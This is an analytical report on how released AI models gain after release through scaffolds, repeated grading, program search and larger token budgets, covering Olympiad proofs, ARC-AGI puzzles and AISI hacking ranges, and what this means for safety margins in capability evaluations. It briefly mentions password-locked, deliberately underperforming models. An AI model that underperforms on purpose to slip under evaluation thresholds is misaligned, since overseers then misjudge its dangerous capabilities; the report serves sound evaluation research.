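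The five gradings matter because wrong solutions to a hard problem far outnumber right ones. Let c be the share of solutions that are correct, t the chance that a correct one passes a grading, and f the chance that a wrong one does. If the gradings are independent, the share of accepted solutions that are correct after n gradings is

c tⁿ / (c tⁿ + (1 − c) fⁿ).

Suppose that 1% of solutions are correct, and that the grader accepts a correct solution with probability t = 0.9 and an incorrect one with probability f = 0.3. After one grading, only about 3% of the accepted solutions are correct. After five, 71% are, but 41% of the correct solutions have been rejected. These inputs are invented, since Huang and Yang did not measure their grader's error rates. They had the impression that the grader seldom missed a critical error and sometimes flagged trivial gaps.

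### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school students six proof problems worth seven points each. MathArena, which tests models on newly published competitions, ran several models on the 2025 problems. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31.6%, or about 13 of the 42 points. According to Epoch AI, that was the top score among models released before the event. Marcus points out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that none of these models did well enough for a bronze medal.

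Huang and Yang reported solutions to five of the six problems with the same model. They later got the same result with xAI's Grok-4, which had scored 21.4% in MathArena's test, and with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 38.1%. They give their accuracy as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. If all five proofs are sound, they would earn 35 points, the total that Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced for their own new systems.

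The grading is the weak point of this comparison. Human graders marked MathArena's solutions, but Huang and Yang name no outside grader for theirs. They printed every proof in full, though, so any mathematician can check them.

In the first two versions of the paper, the prompt also included hints for two problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Both are standard techniques, but a person who has read the problem can pick the right one and save the model a good deal of searching. For the third version, Huang and Yang removed the hints without changing the code and still got solutions to both problems. The later runs with Grok-4 and GPT-5 also used no hints.

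Removing the hints increased the computation required, but the paper doesn't report by how much, or how much computation any of the solutions took. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a rerun of the published code with up to 30 rounds of grading and revision per run, and up to 100 parallel runs until one returned a solution. With two calls per round and the full reasoning allowance for each, one run could use about 2 million tokens and a hundred runs about 200 million. MathArena's 32 drafts could use about 1 million. Most runs would use far less than the maximum, because the software stops a run after ten failed gradings in a row. Even so, the pipeline may have used far more computation than the baseline.

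It also has limits that more runs may not fix. The rerun produced no solution to two problems from a set of advanced proofs. At the Olympiad, all three models failed on Problem 6, which only 6 of the 630 human contestants solved completely. Gemini's attempt to prove that the obvious answer, 4048, was the best possible relied on the false assumption that every tile in the problem must lie entirely on one side of certain squares.

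MathArena later removed most of the doubt about grading by running Huang and Yang's code itself on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a proof contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human participants. With the pipeline it scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third. The contest took place after the code was public, so nobody had tuned the prompts on its problems, and the model couldn't have seen them in training. The pipeline used more computation than the model alone, but later users can add computation too. This is one of the clearest documented cases of a released model reaching a higher score, and it is better evidence than the more famous Olympiad result.

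### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides a research project among agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs in parallel. Reviewer agents read each report, and the agent in charge can mark its work complete only when all the reviewers approve. The system runs on commercially available Gemini models with no special training.

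Epoch AI tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is mainly built on. Three of the 23 had not been solved by any system tested before.

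The comparison isn't like for like, though, because Epoch's standard harness caps the number of tokens a model may use, while the co-mathematician had no cap and up to 48 hours per problem. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that uses more computation, so some of the 29-point gain may come from Deep Think rather than from the reviewing and the division of labour. But Zheng and colleagues found that the co-mathematician beat a single call to Deep Think on 100 problems of their own, which suggests that Deep Think doesn't explain the whole gain.

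*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers of FrontierMath and published a corrected set in June 2026, a month after the 48% result. A wrong answer key can cause a correct solution from either system to be marked as a failure. A gap of 14 problems would probably remain after the corrections, though its exact size might change.

### Searching for programs that solve ARC puzzles

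Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The example pairs provide a partial check, because the solver can test a proposed rule on them. People find most of the puzzles easy.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models described earlier, had GPT-4o write Python programs for each puzzle instead of answering directly. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports that he used 2,048 programs per task. His software ran every program on the example pairs and used the results to choose among them, and GPT-4o then tried to debug the most promising failures. This is the draft-and-revise procedure with automatic grading. The test reliably rules out programs that fail an example, but a program that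 passes them all may still have the wrong rule.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports his results next to GPT-4o's score with a plain prompt. The table gives percentages on the semi-private sets, whose puzzles aren't published, and figures for the later ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Puzzles | System | Main model | Model alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Greenblatt | GPT-4o | 5 | 43 |
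| ARC-AGI-1 | Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 53.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Land | GPT-5.2 | 52.9 | 72.9 |

On the 400 public puzzles, Greenblatt's method raised GPT-4o's score from 9% to 42%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had only one attempt per puzzle, but a second attempt could at most have doubled its score, to no more than 10% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o with search did far better than the newer o1-preview, which scored 18% with the plain prompt.

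It is less clear how much of the 43% to credit to GPT-4o. Programs that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations, without a language model, had reached 40% on a different hidden set, and the pooled entries to a 2020 contest had reached 49%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that search guided by a language model did not yet decisively beat this brute-force method at a similar computing budget. The 43% result shows that a plain prompt was a poor measure of what people could do with GPT-4o, but they might have scored about as well without the model.

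Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million would take almost 16 doublings and add 42 points, or less than three points per doubling. The researchers argued that a score for such a method means little without its computing budget.

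In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman writes that Greenblatt's account made him wonder whether the models could do better if somebody "poked and prodded" them enough. His evolutionary search took first place on the public leaderboard. If he used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer weights might explain a little of his 40-point gain, but hardly most of it.

### ARC-AGI-2 and Johan Land's solver

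The makers of ARC-AGI-2 removed or redesigned puzzles that brute-force search could solve. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, a result ARC Prize announced in February 2026. Land, an independent researcher, generated up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle: 21 with GPT-5.2, seven with Gemini 3 and one with Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates came from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture and some from code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning, and each ranked its top two. The software submitted the two answers that earned the most points from these rankings.

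GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% alone and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. The system therefore scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, its best member among those with a score for the model alone. That gain is about three times the chance error for two runs on 120 puzzles. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2, although many failed calls to OpenAI's service probably inflated the bill. Land also gives 54.0% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his table credits it to a system by the company Poetiq that refines Gemini's answers. The table has no score for Gemini 3 Pro alone, so it doesn't show how much Poetiq added.

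Land developed the method on earlier models during the autumn of 2025 and assembled the final system in December with the newest ones. An outsider with a working scaffold doesn't need months to get more out of a new release. The lead can also disappear quickly. Land reports that newer models had already narrowed it at a fraction of the price.

### GPT-6 Astra: two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people, not only on the share of games won. The largest differences between scaffolds on this benchmark come from memory and involve no search over candidates.

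OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a retest of GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran the test and had an interest in a better score, but the games and the model were the same, and Sol already had a low score on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a jump after release, and it required unusually little change to the setup.

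When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both results on launch day, 3 September. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for the semi-private games:

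| Reasoning effort | Score, standard (%) | Score, adapter (%) | Cost, standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

ARC Prize published Astra's results with both harnesses from the start, so the 37-point gap between the best scores is not an improvement made after release. If ARC Prize had published only the standard result and somebody else had tried the adapter a month later, the same two scores would have looked like a jump. Whether a gap looks like a jump therefore depends partly on how many harnesses the first testers try.

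Mixing results from the two harnesses can also make a change of harness look like progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

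ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, because the standard harness compares models on equal terms and the adapter shows what a customer can get out of Astra. Claude Opus 5 may have a similar gap. Strands Agents claims that the model scored 99.95% with the company's open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The company ran that test itself, and the two scores may come from different games, so the claim needs an outside check before it counts as a jump.

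### When the check is unreliable

ARC Prize argues in its analysis of OpenAI's o1 that search keeps improving the score as long as an external verifier can recognise the right answer. Most work that people want from a model has no such verifier. Land's run on the 120 public puzzles, which contained 167 test grids, shows how many right answers a weaker check can miss. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the grids, so a perfect check would have solved 86%. Taking the two most common answers, much like the self-consistency voting used with GPT-3, would have solved 120 grids. The judges raised this to 127, recovering fewer than a third of the 24 right answers that voting missed, and solved one more grid by combining parts of several wrong candidates.

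The systems' successes and failures look much alike, as two puzzles with few correct candidates show. In the first, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. In the second, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that should have blocked it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers.

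Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument, repeated review sometimes led to a version whose flaw the reviewers missed. They call this rare, but even rare undetected flaws limit how much repeated grading helps. In the earlier example, 71% of the solutions accepted after five independent gradings were correct. If one in a hundred wrong solutions has a flaw that the model never detects, only about a third of accepted solutions are correct, and more gradings barely help. In other cases, agents and reviewers kept disagreeing until the reasoning degenerated, which users learned to recognise as a "death spiral".

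Land stopped having one model call write hints for the next because the hints made the candidates too similar, though he didn't test this with equal computing budgets. He kept the loop in which a model runs its code, sees the error and fixes it. Running the code gives the model new information, while its own commentary may only repeat the original misunderstanding.

An expert can sometimes supply the missing check. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the co-mathematician an open problem in group theory, and a reviewer agent rejected the system's proof. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the rejected proof and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof. A knowledgeable user may therefore get much more from a released model than an automated test does, but only as fast as they can read proofs.

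For open-ended work without such a user, there is little evidence. Land suggests legal analysis and medical diagnosis as possible uses for his method but tested neither. METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agents, which included a trained rater of actions, produced a gain small enough to be due to chance. A large gain on Olympiad proofs or grid puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the gain would be as large in a task such as planning a laboratory experiment, where the real check takes weeks and a wrong plan can look as convincing as a right one.

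## 2025–2026: the same models given larger token budgets

Huang and Yang's proof pipeline and Land's puzzle solver used far more computation than a plain prompt, but they also changed how the models worked on problems. A simpler change is to let the model work for longer with the same prompt and scaffold. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that this could raise scores substantially in some fields.

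### Why tests stop a model early

Evaluators limit the tokens, turns (rounds of action), time or money that an agent can spend on a task. The limits keep a test affordable and put every model on the same terms, but they are harmless only if a longer run would have ended the same way. For a long time, a larger budget mostly added cost without changing the result. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, many earlier models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks.

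The context window was another obstacle to using larger budgets. An agent normally rereads its history before each action, and the reread tokens count toward the total budget. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. After 200 turns, the history fills a 200,000-token window, and the model has processed about 1,000 × 200² / 2 = 20 million tokens. With the window full, it can't use the rest of a 50-million-token budget.

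Compaction gets around this by summarising the older part of the history, as OpenAI did in its ARC-AGI-3 retest. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model write a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, then continued the run from that summary. An agent can compact its history many times, though a summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

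Developers have started to train models to work across several context windows. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the company's first model natively trained to do so. OpenAI also used compaction in all of the model's launch evaluations, so outsiders couldn't later raise those scores just by adding it.

Training may explain more of the difference between old and new models. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. The first improves with extra computation only up to the most it used per task in training, while the second keeps improving beyond that amount. He believes the second kind is more recent and makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for.

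### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

For the March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each used some of their private hacking tasks to test models released before November 2025 and models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained most. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

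In AISI's runs, every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 times the tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 million tokens would therefore add about as many points as raising it from 2 to 4 million, but would use 50 million extra tokens instead of 2 million.

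Individual runs cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and attempts. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of the 71 AISI hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues use would cost about $7,100 per model.

AISI says it ran enough attempts to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so the 8% could change with more attempts. It also couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Compaction is part of the scaffold, so an earlier test with a small budget and no compaction would differ from these runs in both budget and scaffold.

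AISI's simulated network attacks, which it calls cyber ranges, need even larger budgets. In "The Last Ones", an agent already inside a small, undefended corporate network must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compare, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it was too weak, as had Claude Mythos Preview, which was already near the maximum score.

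### One run gives a whole curve

A tester doesn't need separate runs for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each agent with a large budget and noted when it first reached its final score. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it reached that score. The last term is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. An agent that solves a task after 12 million tokens therefore counts as failing at 10 million and succeeding at 20 million. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound.

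The method can understate how well agents perform on small budgets. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens has little reason to hurry, and might have submitted something sooner under a tighter limit. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) says that a sudden rise at the very end of a curve can mean the opposite problem, that agents short of tokens "panicked" and submitted whatever they had.

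### From 2 hours to 14

AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies the same idea to time horizons. AISI fits a curve of success rate against the time an expert would need for a task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. For the best current models, this horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The budget rose twentyfold and the horizon sevenfold. Twentyfold is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 doublings, so each doubling multiplied the horizon by

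7^(1/4.32) ≈ 1.57.

That is, the horizon grew in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.65. One recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range, multiplying by 1.51 with each doubling of tokens.

The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, lists the longest task in the set as 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the 2.5-million-token cap, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI wrote then that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate horizons. Its later estimates use a penalised fit, which restrains the curve when the data alone would push it to an extreme, so they depend partly on the penalty.

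AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its main series because it allows comparisons over time. For models released over the past year, the measured trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

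A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own, AISI compared the time an expert needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. The comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved. The token count grew roughly as expert time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's illustration is much steeper if taken literally, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

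Even so, it suggests that agents fail at longer tasks partly for reasons other than a lack of tokens. Under that relationship, twenty times the tokens should cover tasks at least twenty times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold.

### Mathematics, software and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, larger budgets on five benchmarks outside security. SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, Humanity's Last Exam asks expert questions in many subjects, and HealthBench has a model grade medical answers against doctors' criteria. The table compares results at the upper end of the usual published budgets with results at the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues tried. The last column divides each gain by log₁₀ of the increase in budget.

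| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

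McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets would raise scores on the two software benchmarks only a little. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for Terminal-Bench, where the budget rose by only 37%. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. This result is compatible with McFadyen and colleagues' conclusion if most of the improvement comes before 7.3 million tokens.

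The FrontierMath result is based on twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. The variation between models was almost as large as the gain itself, but it followed a pattern. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while most of the later ones were still improving at 10 million tokens.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. In the second case, as with pass@k, a user would still have to pick out the right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct fix kept it.

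All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computation helps little where an agent can't check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and list missing knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold and the limits of the grader as other possible reasons.

### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run using the whole token budget with ten runs using a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench. The gains on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro were less than three points. On software and mathematics tasks, splitting started to help only at budgets of several million tokens, because each short run needs enough tokens to make progress.

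HealthBench showed the largest gain, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but the grader's errors may account for much of it. When two stronger models agreed on a score, the difference between the grader's score and theirs had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of ten attempts favours answers that the grader scored too high. The researchers argue that the errors cancel because they go both ways, but this would be true only if the scores were averaged.

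Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of the six did worse with it on FrontierMath. But one very long run may still not be the best way to use a capable model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that after the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by starting afresh and keeping the best attempt. On one packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 82% of comparisons. Three sessions also beat ten short ones, by 355 points. A tester who tries only one way of dividing a large budget can therefore still underestimate the model.

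### Software tasks that gained little

METR found less benefit from larger token budgets than AISI did. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation, partly because its scaffold needed more tokens per action with that model. The gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, although METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks.

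A larger budget also did little for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, as described earlier. Yet Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks. Counting as "still improving" required a gain of only one point per tenfold increase in tokens, but the contrast suggests that the benefit of a larger budget depends on the tasks or the scaffold as well as the model.

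*Beyond Success Rate* finds that models get better at capture-the-flag security tasks with more computation, but do not improve in the same way at investigating alerts for a company's defence team. Success at these investigations depends more on using the tools with discipline and finding the right records.

### Were these jumps after release?

Most of these studies show that the token budget in a first test could have been too small, not that a published score was too low. METR's experiment with Opus 4.5 is the closest to a true retest, since the model was already public and METR had already measured its time horizon, but METR found no jump.

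AISI also tested released models in March, but it used private tasks and took the low-budget scores from the same long runs as the high-budget ones. No one had published the low-budget scores beforehand. The later time horizon estimates come closer to a documented jump, because AISI's standard measurements had used 2.5 million tokens. The Decoder lists GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models in AISI's chart, but AISI doesn't name the model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

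McFadyen and colleagues used public benchmarks for which developers had published scores. But they ran subsets of the tasks under different rules, and they warn that their absolute scores aren't comparable with the published ones. Of 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit, so readers often couldn't tell whether an earlier budget was too small.

AISI's second report on Mythos Preview includes the first completion of another cyber range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This improvement can't be attributed to a larger token budget, because Anthropic had supplied a newer version of the model between the two reports.

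### When tokens get cheaper

Falling prices can cause a jump with no change to the model, the prompt or the scaffold. Someone with M dollars who pays p dollars per token can afford M/p tokens and can expect a score of S(M/p). If the price falls, the curve S stays the same, but the same money buys more tokens. On AISI's horizon figures, a tenfold fall in price would multiply the affordable horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5, so a sum that once bought a 2-hour horizon would buy one of about 9 hours.

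Cost per success, Irregular's measure of affordability, is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small token budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again as agents use tokens on runs they have already ruined. If an attack costs $2,000 per attempt and works once in twenty attempts, the cost per success is $40,000, which two tenfold price cuts would reduce to $400. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that attacks costing $100 or even $1,000 are within reach of people who previously lacked the ability to carry them out at scale. The measure is less useful for assessing attacks by a skilled state group on one live target.

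How fast this happens is uncertain. AISI mentions falling prices but doesn't measure them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, but that can include switching to newer, cheaper models. The cost of running one unchanged model probably falls more slowly. An open-weight model gets cheaper to run whenever hardware does, but the owner of a closed model sets its price.

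AISI's hacking tasks now cost $10 a run, so price is hardly a barrier. Price matters more for work that takes people weeks. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. If AISI's longest runs used their full budget of 50 million tokens, they cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost less than $1,200.

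Testing at that scale is harder to afford. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and introduces software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. Cheaper tokens help evaluators too, but evaluators have to run many tasks several times, often with little time before a launch. A user pays only for the task they want done and can wait for the price to fall.

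## What the cases imply for safety margins

Evaluators keep a safety margin because a released model may later do better than it did in their tests. Suppose a model's first score is s, the margin is m, and the dangerous level is D. The evaluator treats the model as dangerous if

s + m ≥ D.

METR gives two ways a model could become more capable after testing. The developer may keep improving it before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders may improve it, particularly if they steal the weights. A wide safety margin catches more of the models that will later cross the capability threshold, but it also restricts models that never will.

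### The cases side by side

The table lists 20 pairs of scores, from the largest gain to the smallest, and three retests that found no clear gain. Months are counted from the model's release to the later result. A comparison is "close" if the change under study probably explains most of the difference, and "loose" if a second model, an unclear model version or different rules could explain much of it. The table leaves out results that compare two unrelated models, such as XBOW's result with GPT-5.

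| Model | Released | Test | Scores (%) | Points | Odds multiplied by | Months | How like-for-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5 → 71 | +66 | 47 | 7 | Close |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | InterCode-CTF | 51 → 93 | +42 | 13 | 7 | Partly: agent tuned on the same tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 14 → 53.6 | +40 | 7.1 | Up to 6 | Loose: version unclear |
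| GPT-4o | May 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 5 → 43 | +38 | 14 | 1 | Partly: one attempt against two |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | International Mathematics Competition | 57.7 → 94.5 | +37 | 13 | 5 | Close, with more computation |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | MultiArith | 8.1 → 44.3 | +36 | 9.0 | 24 | Close, but both scores date from 2022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19 → 48 | +29 | 3.9 | 3 | Loose: no token cap, second system |
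| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7 → 28.3 | +26 | 14 | Up to 17 | Loose: version unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3 → 38.3 | +25 | 4.0 | A few | Close, but run by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9 → 72.9 | +20 | 2.4 | 2 | Loose: other models helped |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 23 → 42.2 | +19 | 2.4 | 2 | Close |
| CodeLlama-34B | Aug 2023 | HumanEval | 48.8 → 67.6 | +19 | 2.2 | 0 | Close, but private training data |
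| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Jan 2025 | AIME 2024 | 28.8 → 43.1 | +14 | 1.9 | 1 | Close, but only 30 problems |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Oct 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 49 → 62.2 | +13 | 1.7 | 2 | Loose: version unclear |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | Terminal-Bench | 50.8 → 61.7 | +11 | 1.6 | 2 | Partly: different harnesses |
| GPT-4, June version | Jun 2023 | METR's agent tasks | 30 → 38 | +8 | 1.4 | 9 | Close, not significant |
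| LLaMA, 13 billion, narrow imitation | Feb 2023 | Natural Questions | 20 → 27 | +7 | 1.5 | 3 | Close |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.7 → 65.4 | +2 | 1.1 | 1 | Loose: second model helped |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 → 73.7 | +1 | 1.0 | 2 | Partly: different harnesses |
| LLaMA, 13 billion, broad imitation | Feb 2023 | Natural Questions | 20 → 15 | −5 | 0.7 | 3 | Close |
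| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Time horizon | No clear change | – | – | 3 | Close |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Time horizon | No clear change | – | – | 6 | Close |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | Professional hacking tasks | Within the margin of error | – | – | Before release | Close |

The odds are only rough estimates for buffer overflows, where a model could get half marks, and for ARC-AGI-3, where the score also depends on the number of moves. Many of the first scores were measured after the model's release, because the people who tried the new method ran the old one alongside it.

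The median gain is about 20 points across all 20 pairs and 19 points across the ten close comparisons alone, so including the loose comparisons barely raises it.

### How large a margin?

The next table counts how many of the 20 gains each margin would have covered. The last column shows how restrictive each margin is by giving the level a model's first score would need to stay below if the danger line were at 50%.

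| Margin | Gains covered, out of 20 | Highest safe first score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 | 40 |
| 20 points | 11 | 30 |
| 30 points | 14 | 20 |
| 40 points | 18 | 10 |
| Odds × 2 | 8 | 33 |
| Odds × 5 | 13 | 17 |
| Odds × 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Odds × 15 | 19 | 6 |

If a safety margin is wide enough to cover nearly every case, a model's first score must be very low to count as safe. Even a margin of 40 points or a factor of 15 doesn't cover GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows. Covering that jump would take a margin of 66 points, which is more than the distance from zero to the line, so no first score would count as safe.

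### A danger line at 50%

An evaluator doesn't need a margin that covers every gain, because a large gain does no harm if the model still ends up below the line. Suppose again that the line is at 50% on each of these tests. The number is arbitrary, and most of the tests measure harmless skills, but the example shows how the errors are distributed.

Fourteen of the 20 first scores were below 50% and would have looked safe. Four were later overtaken by results above the line:

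- GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, which started at 5%
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC-AGI-1, at 14%
- CodeLlama on HumanEval, at 48.8%
- the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, at 49%

A margin of two points would have caught CodeLlama and the upgraded Claude. Catching Claude on the puzzles would have required a margin of 36 points, which would also have flagged six of the ten cases that stayed below the line. Catching GPT-4 Turbo would have required 45 points, a margin that would have flagged nine of the ten.

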